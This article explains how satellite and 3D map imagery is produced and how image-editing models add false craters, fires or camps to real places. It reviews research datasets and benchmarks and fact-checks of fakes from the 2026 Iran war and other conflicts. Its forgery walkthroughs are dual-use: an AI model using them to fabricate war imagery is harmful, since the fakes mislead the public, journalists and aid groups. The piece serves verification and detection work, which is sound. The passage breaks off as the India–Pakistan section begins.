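# AI-edited satellite and 3D map images of real places: how they deceive and how they are checked

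## What is a satellite or 3D map image, and in what ways can it be false?

An overhead image is a picture of the ground taken from a satellite or an aircraft, or a view that software renders from such pictures, like the 3D cities in Google Earth. People use these images when a place is too dangerous or too hard to reach. *An Overview on the Generation and Detection of Synthetic and Manipulated Satellite Images* (Abady, Cannas and colleagues, 2022) mentions their use in recording troop deployments, assessing war damage and rebutting misinformation. In an AI-edited overhead image, an image model has added something to a real place that was never there, such as a bomb crater, a flood, a military camp or a reactor.

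Genuine overhead images go through a good deal of processing, which leaves seams, odd colours and uncertain dates. A viewer who notices something strange in a fake can therefore easily attribute it to processing.

### From the sensor to the map

Most familiar satellite pictures come from passive sensors, which record sunlight reflected from the ground. Radar satellites send out their own pulses and measure the echoes, so they also work at night and through cloud. Some passive sensors, such as the one on the commercial American satellite WorldView-2, are push-broom sensors, which sweep a line of detectors across the ground as the satellite moves. Software then stitches the resulting strips together. Planet's SkySat satellites instead take overlapping frames, each showing a whole scene at one moment.

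The detail an image can show depends above all on its ground sample distance, the width of ground that one pixel covers. Sentinel-2, the European Union's land-monitoring mission, records 13 bands of light. Abady and colleagues give a ground sample distance of 10 metres for the sharpest four bands and 20 or 60 metres for the rest. The Polar Geospatial Center's *Vantor Satellite Constellation*, a guide from the University of Minnesota, lists 34 centimetres when pointed straight down for the WorldView Legion satellites, which are among the newest commercial ones. A car four and a half metres long spans about thirteen pixels in a WorldView Legion image and less than half a pixel in a Sentinel-2 image. Sentinel-2 images can confirm a flood or a large burn scar, but not whether a particular truck stood in a particular yard.

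The 34-centimetre figure applies only to the panchromatic band, which records brightness without colour. The same satellites have a colour resolution of 1.36 metres, so a sharp colour picture combines separate measurements. Schottenfels (2020), in *Ask a Techspert*, an interview with Google's geographic data strategist, explains that Google receives red, green, blue and panchromatic images separately and then lines them up. As a result, even in a genuine image, a fast-moving aeroplane can appear as several identical planes in different colours, and the overlap between images can make a ship sailing normally look sunken.

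Low resolution also helps a forger because there is less detail to get right, according to *Using Game Engines and Machine Learning to Create Synthetic Satellite Imagery* (2024). The paper conjectures that observers trust satellite pictures partly because they know real ones are complex and expensive to produce, but it did not test this.

The next step is to correct the image for terrain and viewing angle. A raw aerial photograph is a perspective view, so its scale changes with the height of the ground. Penn State's course page *7.8 Orthoimagery* gives the scale of a photograph taken straight down as *f / H*, where *f* is the focal length of the lens and *H* is the camera's height above the ground. With a six-inch lens at 20,000 feet, the scale is 1:40,000. Over a plateau 2,000 feet high, the camera is 18,000 feet above the surface, so the scale becomes 1:36,000. High ground also appears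 shifted outward from the point directly beneath the camera. This effect, called relief displacement, can make a straight pipeline look crooked where it crosses hills.

Orthorectification removes the distortion by using software to move each pixel toward or away from that central point. How far a pixel moves depends on the elevation of the ground and the pixel's distance from the centre. According to Esri's *What is orthorectified imagery*, the process needs a description of the sensor, the sensor's position and orientation for every image, and a model of the terrain. The result has one scale throughout and shows every point as if from directly overhead, which no single camera could do. It also fits over a map, which makes geolocation, the matching of a picture's features to reference imagery, much easier.

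### Mosaics, 3D models and their dates

Google Earth and Google Maps combine images from state agencies, geological surveys and commercial suppliers into a continuous mosaic. The images were taken on different days, in different light and weather. Schottenfels reports that in 2020 Google aimed to update its satellite images of big cities every year, medium-sized cities every two years and smaller ones every three years.

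The date on the screen may not be the exact day an image was taken, and it may not apply to the whole view. Google's help page *How images are collected* says that some images come from the supplier with a single date and others with only a range. For a range, the "Imagery Date" is the oldest possible day, so a photograph labelled "Summer 1995" is dated 1 June 1995. In a mosaic of aerial images, the date may change as the cursor moves, and no date appears over the seam between two images. One half of a view can therefore predate a fire or demolition that the other half shows, and a screenshot of that view includes at most one date.

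The 3D views start from aerial photographs. Google takes them from planes with five cameras, one pointing down and the others forward, back, left and right, according to PhoneArena's *Google explains how Earth's incredible 3D imagery and Pixel's live wallpapers were made*, which summarises a 2017 Google video. The planes fly back and forth like a lawn mower, as Dennis (2017) puts it in *Google Earth's incredible 3D imagery, explained*, so they photograph each building from many positions. Software then estimates how far away each part of a photograph is, much as a person judges depth from the slightly different views of two eyes, and records the distances in a depth map. It combines the depth maps into a mesh, a continuous surface in the shape of the ground and buildings, and lays the original photographs over it as texture.

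A user can view the 3D model from any angle, including angles from which no camera took a picture. Google shows no collection date for 3D imagery because the photographs behind it come from several dates. A suspicious screenshot of a 3D view is harder to check because, although it comes from real photographs, it looks slightly artificial even before anyone edits it and doesn't show the place on any particular day.

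### Who controls the pictures

Google decides what Google Earth displays, but much of the imagery belongs to others, whose names appear in the copyright line. The Sentinel-2 satellites are part of Copernicus, the Earth observation part of the EU's space programme. According to the European Space Agency's page *Introducing Sentinel-2*, the European Commission owns them once they are in orbit. A pair of them covers all land surfaces, returning every five days at the equator, and anyone may download the corrected images for free.

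The sharpest images mostly come from companies. The two major American suppliers are Planet Labs, based in California, and Vantor, which was the imagery half of Maxar until October 2025. The private equity firm Advent International bought Maxar for $6.4 billion in 2023 and split it in two. Advent kept both halves, according to Forecast International's *Maxar retires its name as Vantor and Lanteris emerge from corporate split* (2025). Breaking Defense's *What's in a name* (2025) reports that Vantor operates six WorldView Legion imaging satellites and four older ones.

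Companies and governments restricted access to satellite images in 2026, after American and Israeli strikes on Iran began a war on 28 February. Planet first delayed its high-resolution images of the Middle East by 96 hours, then extended the delay to two weeks in March, according to Al-Monitor's *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (2026). Vantor also delayed or blocked images. In July the EU agreed to an American request to delay data over the Gulf from Sentinel-2 and its radar counterpart, Sentinel-1, by 24 hours, as Al Arabiya's *EU grants US request to delay satellite images' release* (2026) reported.

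The restrictions lasted much of the year. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) reported in November that they also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon, citing a New York Times opinion piece by the analyst Ollie Ballinger and the journalist Zach Toombs. Planet told its customers that it was acting at the US government's request. Vantor said it was following its own policies, though the government is the largest customer of both companies. Planet has since restored some access. Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, doubted that the restrictions worked, since competitors, including Chinese ones, quickly offered images of the same places. The restrictions may still hurt journalists and aid groups, who have less to compare a fake image with while they wait for a genuine recent one.

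### Four kinds of falsehood

Someone who posts an overhead image usually claims that it shows a certain place, on a certain date, with certain things on the ground. Any of these claims can be false, even if the image is unaltered.

The easiest way to deceive with a satellite or 3D map image is to give a genuine one a false caption or date. Someone might present an old picture of a burning depot as last night's strike, or a flood in one country as a flood in another. Checking the pixels for tampering won't reveal the problem, because the image itself is unaltered. The mislabeling can also be an honest mistake, since viewers can easily misread the date on a mosaic.

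Editing an image by hand takes more work, but Abady and colleagues note that standard programs such as Photoshop and GIMP are enough for simple manipulations. *GDD* (Arndt, Dias and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of fake overhead images from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, distinguishes two classic techniques. In copy-move, the forger copies part of an image and pastes it elsewhere in the same image, for instance to turn one parked aircraft into six. In a splice, the pasted content comes from a different image. Both techniques leave the remaining pixels unchanged, but the forger has to match the shadows, colours and ground sample distance by eye.

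A satellite image can also be wholly invented. *Deepfake Geography* (2025) describes how image generators such as StyleGAN2 and Stable Diffusion can produce convincing satellite pictures of places that don't exist. Such pictures have honest uses, and the 2024 work with game engines produced its imagery for a tabletop exercise in verification. They are less effective as disinformation about a real town, because the invented street plan won't match the real one.

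An AI edit of a genuine scene avoids this weakness. The forger starts from a real overhead image, the base image, and uses a model to change part of it, for example by adding a crater or a camp. The roads, rivers and rooftops still match the map, so a person who looks the place up will find it and may take the match as confirmation that the fake crater or camp is real too.

Such edits differ in how much of the original image they keep. Arndt and colleagues made some of their fakes by cutting out the region that the model had changed and splicing it into the authentic image. This keeps the original pixels everywhere except in that region and along its blended edge. For other fakes, they kept the model's whole output, a method called full regeneration. Even the parts of these images that look untouched are synthetic, although a viewer may see no difference between the two kinds of fake.

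Researchers have been slow to collect examples of partly altered images. *Towards a satellite image manipulation and deepfake localization benchmark dataset* (2026) presents a prototype dataset with only 30 altered and 30 authentic images. According to the paper, earlier collections either consisted of fully generated images or did not mark which pixels had changed.

### From Tacoma to general-purpose editors

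False geography is much older than AI. Mapmakers have long planted fictitious "paper towns" on their maps to catch people who copy their work, and an official Michigan highway map of the 1970s included two invented towns, Beatosu and Goblu, as a joke about a college sports rivalry. Concern about AI-made satellite images reached the public in 2019, when Todd Myers, a technology official at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said of the Chinese, "They're already doing it right now." The remark, quoted in the slides *Deep Fake Geography?* (Zhao, 2022), came with no public examples.

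Bo Zhao, a geographer at the University of Washington, and his colleagues looked for such images to study but could not get access to any, so they made their own. They made a neighbourhood of Tacoma, Washington, look like Beijing. Their paper, *Deep fake geography?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), brought the phrase "deepfake geography" to wide notice.

The team used a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which two neural networks train against each other. A generator produces images, a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves in response to the other. Their version, CycleGAN, learns to translate in two directions. One generator, *G*, turns a piece of street map *x* into a satellite image, and another, *F*, turns a satellite image *y* back into a map. Training seeks to balance three terms:

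*L* = *L*<sub>GAN</sub>(*G*) + *L*<sub>GAN</sub>(*F*) + *β* · *L*<sub>cyc</sub>

The first two terms reflect how well each generator fools its discriminator. The last, *L*<sub>cyc</sub>, is the average size of *F*(*G*(*x*)) − *x* plus that of *G*(*F*(*y*)) − *y*. It penalises the model when a map translated into a satellite image and back no longer resembles the original, and *β* sets the weight of this penalty. The penalty helps keep the streets in place while their appearance changes.

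The researchers trained the model on maps and satellite images of Beijing, then gave it a street map of Tacoma. It produced an image of Tacoma's road network with taller buildings that cast dark shadows. A version trained on Seattle produced low buildings and greenery along the same streets. The University of Washington noted in its announcement of the study that a casual viewer might attribute the strange colours and shadows to poor image quality. According to GeekWire, the full set held 8,064 images, half of them genuine images of the three cities and half fake images of Tacoma, split equally between the Seattle and Beijing styles. The team then used the set to test ways of detecting such fakes, which Zhao described as the purpose of the work.

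The Tacoma pictures differ from the edits that cause trouble now. They started from a street map, replaced the whole surface of the city, and showed no newsworthy event. The team also had to gather maps and images of a second city and train a model on them before it could produce any fakes.

General-purpose models have removed that step. Arndt and colleagues generated entire overhead scenes from written descriptions with Stable Diffusion 3.5 and two versions of FLUX.2, without further training. For local edits, they still used RSPaint, a model specialised in overhead imagery. But ordinary image editors now accept a picture and a written instruction, and in July 2026 Google offered to generate custom images directly from Google Earth's satellite, aerial and 3D views.

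In 2022, Abady and colleagues wrote that common image tools often did not work on satellite data, partly because the data has so many bands. This is still an obstacle to forging a complete Sentinel-2 file, whose 13 bands must agree with one another, but a picture for social media needs only the red, green and blue bands.

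## How does an image model add a false event to a real place?

General-purpose image editors take a picture and a written request, such as "flood the streets along the river", and return an altered picture within seconds. Many use diffusion, in which a neural network starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image remains. Some editors built into large chat models may instead generate the picture piece by piece. Google and OpenAI have not published the full designs of their editors, but researchers have described others in enough detail to explain how editing works.

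### From request to picture

The editor first uses an encoder to compress the base image into a smaller grid of numbers, called a latent. A decoder can later turn a latent back into pixels. In Stable Diffusion, each position in the grid stands for a block of eight by eight pixels. Another network converts the written request into numbers.

The editor then makes a latent for the new picture out of noise. Batifol, Diagne and colleagues (2025), in *FLUX.1 Kontext*, explain how the German company Black Forest Labs trained an editor to do this with flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. During training, the company mixed the latent *x* of a finished image with random noise *ε*:

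*z*<sub>t</sub> = (1 − *t*) · *x* + *t* · *ε*

At *t* = 0 the mixture is the clean image, and at *t* = 1 it is pure noise. The network learns to predict *ε* − *x*, the direction from the image to the noise. Suppose one number in the clean latent is 0.8 and the noise at that position is −0.4. At *t* = 0.5, the mixture is 0.2. The correct prediction is −1.2, and subtracting half of that from 0.2 recovers the clean value, 0.8.

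To make an edit, the model starts from pure noise, predicts a direction, moves the noisy latent a small step in the opposite direction, and repeats. This usually takes 50 to 250 runs of the network, but further training lets FLUX.1 Kontext use fewer and produce a 1024 by 1024 pixel image in three to five seconds. At every step, the network receives the noisy latent, the request and the latent of the base image. The model uses the base image only as an input and doesn't paint on it.

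An editor has to balance the base image against the request. Brooks, Holynski and Efros (2022), in *InstructPix2Pix*, gave an early instruction-following editor a separate control for each. Their network estimates the noise three times: with neither input, with the image *I* alone, and with both the image and the text *T*. The editor combines the estimates like this, where ∅ marks a missing input:

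*ε̃* = *ε*(∅, ∅) + *s*<sub>I</sub> · [*ε*(*I*, ∅) − *ε*(∅, ∅)] + *s*<sub>T</sub> · [*ε*(*I*, *T*) − *ε*(*I*, ∅)]

The first bracket is the difference the base image makes, and the second is the difference the request makes. Raising *s*<sub>I</sub> keeps the result closer to the original, while raising *s*<sub>T</sub> pushes it toward the requested change. If the request has too little weight, an edit meant to show earthquake damage leaves the town standing, and if the base image has too little, the streets shift from their real positions.

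Some editors also accept a mask that marks the region to fill. Filling a masked region is called inpainting. The model in *Text2Earth* (2025), trained on overhead images, can replace a lake with grassland or put a road through a forest this way.

Finally, the decoder turns the finished latent into pixels. Compressing the original image into a latent loses some detail, so the decoded picture differs from the original even without an edit. Batifol and colleagues encoded and decoded 4,096 ordinary photographs and compared the results with the originals using the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a measure in decibels that rises as two pictures become more alike. The FLUX autoencoder (the encoder and decoder together) scored 31.1 decibels, and an older Stable Diffusion autoencoder scored 25.0. On the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, those scores correspond to typical errors of about 7 and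 14 levels. A viewer would hardly notice an error of 7 levels in a rooftop, even though the pixel values differ from those the satellite recorded.

### Why the addition fits the scene

A diffusion-type editor does much of the colour and shadow matching that a forger working by hand has to do by eye. A mechanism called attention lets each part of the new picture draw on every part of the base image and the request. The colour of a crater's rim can therefore depend on the soil around it, and the direction of its shadow can depend on the shadows of nearby houses. The model learned to do this from a very large number of pictures in which objects match their surroundings, and it doesn't calculate the position of the sun.

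Image generators seem to represent light and geometry internally. *PDA++* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that recovered a scene's lighting from a pretrained generator, and other work that estimated depth from a generator's internal features.

*Do Image Editing Models Understand Lighting?* (Küchler, Feiden and colleagues, 2026) compared lighting changes made by six image editors with real photographs. The researchers photographed about 1,000 indoor views with a lamp on and off, then asked each editor to switch the lamp. The best editors came close to the real shadows and reflections. Google's Nano Banana Pro ranked first, and Qwen-Image-Edit, which anyone can download, ranked third. All six made more errors where little of the lamp's light reached. The results suggest that editors can also handle outdoor shadows, but the study did not test sunlight on a city.

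*PICABench* (2025), a test of physical realism published eight months earlier, however, found that editing models often carried out a request but neglected its physical effects. For example, removing an object should also remove its shadow and reflections.

Viewing angle is harder to get right than colour. *PhysInsert* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had editors place a given object in a computer-rendered scene, then compared the result with a rendering that really contained the object. It measured how much the object's outline overlapped the correct one and how far off the scene's depth was.

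| Editor | Overlap with correct outline | Relative depth error (0 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 32% | 0.31 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 44% | 0.22 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 48% | 0.21 |
| PhysInsert | 56% | 0.12 |

Gong and colleagues made PhysInsert by training Qwen-Image-Edit further with information about the scene's three-dimensional shape. The improvement from this training suggests that ordinary editors learn only part of the geometry from flat pictures.

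### Screenshots and oblique views

A screenshot of a map is enough for a base image because an editor uses only the visible colours, not the coordinates or the record of when the sensor took the picture. Google Earth's own image function also works from a captured view. According to Google's *Generate images with Nano Banana (Experimental)*, clicking "Create image" captures the current map view and uses it as the base.

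A screenshot also has enough pixels. *RS-RIE-Bench* (Dong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested eight editors on satellite images and gave Nano Banana 2 pictures of 1024 by 1024 pixels, or about one million pixels. A full-screen capture at 1920 by 1080 has about two million. How much ground detail it shows still depends on the imagery and the zoom level, but a more complete satellite file wouldn't help this kind of editor much.

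In an oblique view, such as a screenshot of Google Earth's 3D buildings, the size of an added object has to match its distance from the camera. A truck 500 metres away looks twice as long as the same truck at 1,000 metres, whereas an orthorectified image has one scale throughout. An added building also needs visible walls and has to hide whatever stands behind it.

Oblique views from a 3D map may be easier for an image model to edit than overhead satellite images, because they look more like the ordinary photographs that dominate its training. The 3D map combines photographs from several dates, so its shadows may point in different directions before anyone edits it. A shadow that points the wrong way is therefore weaker evidence of an edit than it would be in a single satellite image.

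### Splices and full regeneration

*TGIF2* (Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of inpainted photographs, distinguishes splices from full regeneration, as the Oak Ridge researchers do. A splice takes only the edited region from the model, while full regeneration can change every pixel, even where the scene looks the same.

A splice with a hard edge would be easy to spot, so the software usually blends the border. Arndt and colleagues did this for the splices in their Oak Ridge dataset with the formula

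*I*<sub>m</sub> = *α* · *I*<sub>src</sub> + (1 − *α*) · *I*<sub>t</sub>

Here *I*<sub>t</sub> is the original image, *I*<sub>src</sub> is the inserted content and *I*<sub>m</sub> is the result. The weight *α* comes from the mask, which the researchers blurred so that it falls gradually from 1 inside the region to 0 outside.

Suppose a pale field has a brightness of 180 and the model has drawn a dark crater on it with a brightness of 60. The final brightness of each pixel depends on *α*, the weight given to the model's version. In the middle of the crater, *α* is 1 and the result is 60. Near the edge, *α* might be 0.25, which gives 0.25 · 60 + 0.75 · 180 = 150. Farther out, *α* is 0 and the pixel stays at 180. A colour image needs the same calculation for red, green and blue.

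In full regeneration, the model generates the whole image again and doesn't blend the original pixels back in. Even the pixel far from the crater passes through the encoder, the denoising and the decoder, so its value might change to 176 or 185. Mareen and colleagues show a portrait in which the model was asked only to add skis but also slightly changed the person's teeth, sunglasses and beard.

The kind of fake a person makes often depends on the tool. In early 2024, Adobe Firefly in Photoshop returned splices with a gradient border. Tools that take an instruction without a mask, such as FLUX.1 Kontext, return the whole decoded picture. Users can then make a splice by pasting the changed part into the original.

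*SatEdit* (Talha and Amer, 2026) measured how much an overhead image changes outside the region an editor is supposed to alter. It compared three general editors with its own on 20 test images. Nano Banana 2 preserved the surroundings best, but when it added an object, the area outside the mask scored only 14.4 decibels, or a typical brightness error of about 49 levels. When it removed an object, the score was 22.1 decibels, or about 20 levels. These errors are much larger than those from the FLUX autoencoder alone. Part of the difference may come from small shifts of the whole picture, since moving a road by a pixel or two changes many pixel values even though the road looks the same.

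A splice therefore has a boundary between recorded and generated pixels that a forensic method can look for, while a fully regenerated picture has none. A screenshot of a splice makes this difference less clear because resizing and compression alter every pixel, but the pixels outside the edit still come from the satellite's measurements.

### How Oak Ridge made its fakes

Researchers at Oak Ridge needed convincing fakes with a known edited region. For the prototype dataset in *Towards a satellite image manipulation and deepfake localization benchmark dataset*, they used RSPaint, a version of Stable Diffusion trained further on overhead images. RSPaint takes a base image, a mask and a reference picture of the object to insert.

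The model tended to enlarge the object until it filled the mask, whatever the object's real size. It also worked poorly unless the mask covered between 15% and 30% of the picture. Masks in large satellite images rarely fall in that range. For example, a mask of 100 by 100 pixels covers about 0.06% of an image of 4096 by 4096 pixels.

The researchers gave the model a smaller crop around the mask, then put the altered region back into the full image. For objects such as aircraft and houses, they also made the mask the same size in metres as the object in the reference picture. This required knowing each image's ground sample distance, which someone working from a screenshot may not know.

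RSPaint did not choose a sensible location either, so the researchers placed each object by hand. This limited the prototype to ten inpainted images, alongside ten with pasted objects and ten with randomly pasted squares. *PDA++* automates the choice with a planning stage that searches for a position and orientation suited to the surroundings. *PDA++* warns that improving an object's appearance later can't fix a bad location, such as a ship on land.

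The larger Oak Ridge dataset contains 418 splices of inpainted content and 418 fully regenerated images, all made with RSPaint. For the regenerated images, the mask marks the region the researchers asked the model to change, even though the other pixels are new too. The dataset also contains 1,574 copy-move fakes and splices of real content.

### What the models get wrong

Scale errors arise because an editing model works in pixels, not metres. In an ordinary photograph, a car can be almost any size, depending on its distance from the camera. But in a satellite image with a ground sample distance of 34 centimetres per pixel, a car drawn 30 pixels long would measure more than ten metres. The surrounding roads and vehicles indicate the right size, but the model isn't constrained to match them.

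Shadows go wrong for a similar reason. In a single satellite frame, the sun is so far away that the shadows of upright objects on level ground all point the same way, but the editor only imitates nearby shadows. In *RS-RIE-Bench*, Dong and colleagues found small shadow errors near the edited object in images from FLUX.2 and Seedream, an editor from the Chinese company ByteDance.

Generated ground often has odd or repeated texture. When Arndt and colleagues generated whole images, some from Stable Diffusion 3.5 were symmetrical about the centre or had tiny buildings in a grid. Some from a small FLUX.2 model showed the ground at a slant or gave small structures a strange texture. When Talha and Amer asked Nano Banana 2 for a road, it produced a plain white strip. This is probably because a short request specifies few of the hundreds of small details in an overhead scene, so the model fills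 in the rest with whatever is typical of its training pictures, few of which show the ground from above.

A model asked to add a disaster can also change too little of the image. *RS-RIE-Bench* includes 180 requests for earthquakes, floods, wildfires and wind damage. Some results showed damage that was too weak or covered too small an area, and others changed only one building when the request called for many. Small objects are especially easy for a model to miss. A car 13 pixels long and 5 wide takes up less than two blocks of Stable Diffusion's latent grid, so the model has little information about it. The test's wording may also have limited the damage, since every disaster request ended by telling the model to keep the background details unchanged, which is much the same as what a forger would want.

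An edit may also change the rest of the picture. Among results that lost marks for changes outside the target area, 54% had been cropped, rescaled or moved, and 42% had redrawn or warped backgrounds. Among those that lost marks for image quality, 86% were too sharp. An analyst who has the original can detect an edit from the excess sharpness, but other viewers may think the sharper picture looks better.

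Newer editors have reduced several of these faults. Küchler and colleagues write that older models often changed parts of a photograph they had not been asked to change, while the latest ones preserve a scene almost pixel for pixel. Editors do less well on overhead images. *RS-RIE-Bench* scores each edit from 1 to 5 on how plausible the change is, how well the surroundings are preserved, and image quality. OpenAI's gpt-image-2 scored 5 on all three in 24% of cases and at least 4 on all three in 61%. The figures were 13% and 44% for Nano Banana 2, and 0.6% and 11% for a 2025 version of Qwen-Image-Edit.

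GPT-5.1, an AI model, gave these marks. Four human experts reviewed 832 of the results and mostly agreed, though they were somewhat stricter about the edits it rated highest. But each editor had only one attempt at each request, while a person making a fake can try repeatedly and post the best result. Most viewers also will not compare it with the original as closely as the judges did. The 61% is therefore probably a better guide to the risk than the 24%.

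Specialised models can do even better at particular tasks. Arndt and colleagues describe the output of RSPaint and of NeDS, a model built to simulate disaster damage, as highly realistic beside genuine satellite images. Objects inserted by *PDA++* were realistic enough to help train software that recognises rare objects. Adding them to the training data raised the software's average score by 17.7 percentage points.

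It is less clear whether newer editors have solved the problem of scale. None of these tests measured an added object in metres, and the general editors that Talha and Amer tried in 2026 still produced some objects of implausible size.

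## Which altered satellite images have circulated in wars and disasters?

Since 2025, fact-checkers have exposed altered satellite images from the fighting between India and Pakistan, the war with Iran and the war in Ukraine. Several spread widely despite mistakes that a patient forger would have caught. One picture of an Indian air base had over a million views on X.

Some of these images appear to have been edited with AI, and others by hand. Brady Africk, an open-source investigator (someone who establishes facts from public pictures, maps and records), told the news agency AFP in March 2026 that odd angles, blurred details and invented features are signs of AI (Chopra, *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation*). In other cases, he said, someone seems to have laid marks of damage over an otherwise unchanged satellite image. These clues aren't decisive, because a forger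 can also paste AI-made damage into an original by hand.

### The Bahrain base presented as a radar in Qatar

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, Iran's Revolutionary Guard announced that it had completely destroyed an American early-warning radar in Qatar. Tehran Times, an English-language newspaper aligned with the Iranian state, relayed the announcement on X without a picture, according to *Fact Check* (Thompson, 2026), from the fact-checking site Lead Stories. The newspaper also posted two satellite images that it said showed the radar before and after an Iranian drone strike.

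Both images actually show a US naval base in Manama, Bahrain, the headquarters of the Fifth Fleet. DW's *Fact check* (2026) matched the "before" image to a Google Earth capture dated 10 February 2025. The "after" image was the same capture, edited to add damage to the buildings.

BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, recognised the fake partly because three vehicles parked outside the base were in exactly the same positions in the "after" image and in the capture from February 2025. If the "after" image were a genuine picture from March 2026, nobody could have moved them for over a year. The altered image began circulating on 1 March, a day after the first real strikes on the base, according to the BBC report, which UNB republished as *AI-generated misinformation about Iran war spreads widely online*.

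Technical checks also found evidence of AI. Summers (2026), in *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media*, ran the image through the detector for SynthID, a watermark that Google hides in an image's pixels. According to the detector, Google AI had made "all or part" of the image. Summers also found buildings at the top and bottom of the "after" image that were missing from the "before" image, and DW noticed that existing buildings had changed shape. These changes away from the main damage suggest that the whole image was regenerated rather than spliced.

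Reports of the image's reach differ because they count different things. DW reported over 950,000 views for the Tehran Times post alone. Chopra wrote on 9 March that the image had gained "millions of views" across social media in several languages, which would include copies posted by other people. Both figures can be right, but Chopra does not break the larger one down by post or platform. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1494* (2026) also mentions millions of views, but it relies on the AFP report, so it isn't a separate count.

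BOOM's *Can we trust Google Earth as evidence anymore?* says the image passed 950,000 views before anyone fact-checked it. This is doubtful, because DW published its view count on 29 March, and BBC Verify and the fact-checking site Misbar had already debunked the image by 3 March. Some of the views may have come from people who already knew it was fake.

Money was probably not the main reason for this post. X pays some users for popular posts, and its head of product said about 99% of accounts sharing AI-generated war footage were trying to profit from these payments. But Timothy Graham, a digital media specialist at Queensland University of Technology, estimated for BBC Verify that X pays only 8 to 12 dollars per million views by verified users. At that rate, 950,000 views would earn at most about 11 dollars. The payments are more worthwhile for accounts that post a lot, and users need five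 million views in three months to qualify.

Iran did damage the Bahrain base. The Maritime Executive's *Satellite Imaging Reveals Drone Strike Damage at US Navy Base in Bahrain* (2026) summarised a New York Times analysis that found two large radomes (domes that cover radar or communications antennas) or satellite terminals destroyed, along with half of a warehouse complex. An Associated Press report in Newsday (2026) described similar losses in a Planet image from 1 March, and damage to another building in an image from 6 March. Summers noted that the real damage included the white dome visible in the Tehran Times pictures, but its details differed from those in the fake.

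The radar in Qatar seems to have been hit too. Beaule, Charalambous and Inal (2026), in *US and allied radar sites in the Middle East struck*, report that in a satellite image from 3 March, Sam Lair, a researcher at the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, identified debris from the radar's northeastern face and water left by firefighters. Photographs from the ground later showed burnt components and wiring, according to The Aviationist (2026), but they could not establish whether the radar was beyond repair. The newspaper's claim was therefore at least partly true, although the picture published with it was false and showed the wrong country.

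Another fake picture of the same radar appeared on X on 3 March. It showed a single eight-sided antenna face, while the real radar has three round ones on a much larger building. Thompson could disprove it just by looking up the site on Google Maps. The same check would have worked less well on the Bahrain image if Tehran Times had named the right base, because the surroundings in that image were real.

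### Ras Laffan and the false MizarVision accounts

MizarVision is a Shanghai company that analyses satellite images. It publishes only on the Chinese platforms Weibo and WeChat, and in February 2026 it warned that any account using its name on X was an impostor. DW describes one such account, created in January, that used the company's logo and gave its location as "Chinatown, Portland". The account has since been taken down.

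A black-and-white picture posted online showed plumes of smoke rising from Ras Laffan, an industrial city in Qatar. DW found that the tanks matched the real layout on Google Earth but that the plumes were nearly identical, as if every explosion had reached the same stage at once. It concluded that someone had cloned the plumes. This looks like copy-move editing, which requires no AI. The lack of colour would not have looked suspicious in a satellite image, and it meant the forger didn't have to match the smoke's colour to the scene.

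Here too, the place really had been attacked. Human Rights Watch's *locator map of Ras Laffan in Qatar* (2026) reports that at least two sections of the industrial city appeared damaged after Iranian attacks on 18 and 19 March. Damage to a heat transfer tower disrupted several production lines.

DW also examined a colour image of the Persian Gulf that an X user presented as burning oil fields in Qatar. It had the visible mark of Google's Gemini in its lower right corner. DW thought someone had probably taken a real satellite image and used AI to add the fires, which did not look like fire and smoke seen from orbit at that scale. DW gives no view count for this image or the picture of Ras Laffan.

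The MizarVision name also appears in a case where AI altered an image of a real event. On 28 February, an X account posted a colour image of a ship burning at Iran's Konarak naval base. It closely resembled a picture that the satellite company Vantor had released earlier that day, but Vantor's picture came from WorldView-1, which records only in black and white. Stephen Wood, who runs Vantor's News Bureau, said that someone had used an AI program to add the colour. In SpaceNews' *Do AI tools undermine trust in geospatial imagery?*, he said he had never before seen anyone digitally alter one of the company's images without permission.

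SpaceNews attributes the colour version to MizarVision, but the company says it has no accounts on X, so an impostor may have posted it. The burning ship was real, but the model only estimated the colours, so nobody could use them to judge what was on fire.

### Painted aircraft and scenes with no known location

According to a popular story in March 2026, American and Israeli forces wasted a strike on pictures of aircraft that Iran had painted on the ground. A satellite image illustrating the story spread on Instagram, Threads and X. Tal Hagin, an information warfare analyst, pointed out to AFP that the coordinates in the image were gibberish. AFP also detected SynthID, Google's watermark for AI-generated content, in the image.

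Islam (2026), in *Image claiming U.S. struck painted fighter jets at an Iranian base*, traced one version to a Facebook page that posted it on 6 March. The image shows three aircraft shapes on an airfield, with a large crater where the middle one had been. The caption said that Iran had used the trick at more than a hundred air bases. The post had over 224,000 reactions, 12,000 shares and 6,500 comments when Islam wrote about it. Reactions require a click, so this post may have reached far more people than the Tehran Times one, though the two platforms' figures aren't directly comparable.

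Fact Crescendo's *Iran Did Not Confirm Painted Aircraft Decoys in Viral “Satellite” Images* examined two of the viral images and found Google's SynthID AI watermark in both. It found no Iranian statement confirming the painted decoys, although Iran has used other decoys, such as mock missile launchers.

It is less certain that these images began as pictures of a real place. The heat map from Islam's SynthID check marked the entire image as AI-generated. An image generated from a text description would give this result, but so might a picture of a real airfield that a model had fully regenerated. The fact-checks do not match the scene to an actual air base.

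A picture shared online of a wrecked US base in Kuwait probably showed a base that does not exist. Full Fact's *Fake photo of damaged US base in Kuwait shared online* compared it with satellite views of several American bases in the country and found none with the same arrangement of buildings. It also found SynthID, a watermark that Google's AI tools add to images, in the picture. Iran had struck real bases in Kuwait, so the general claim that bases there had been hit was true.

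After militants attacked Niamey airport in Niger on 29 January 2026, images appeared online that seemed to show the main civilian terminal on fire. Vantor compared them with a photograph its GeoEye-1 satellite had taken the same day and concluded that the smoke and fires were almost certainly AI-generated. Wood told SpaceNews that the picture showed a different airport. Whoever spread the Bahrain image had also labelled a picture of somewhere else with the name of a place in the news.

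### India and Pakistan in 2025

After India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, supporters of both sides posted altered satellite images. Pham (2025) examined three of them for the broadcaster FRANCE 24.

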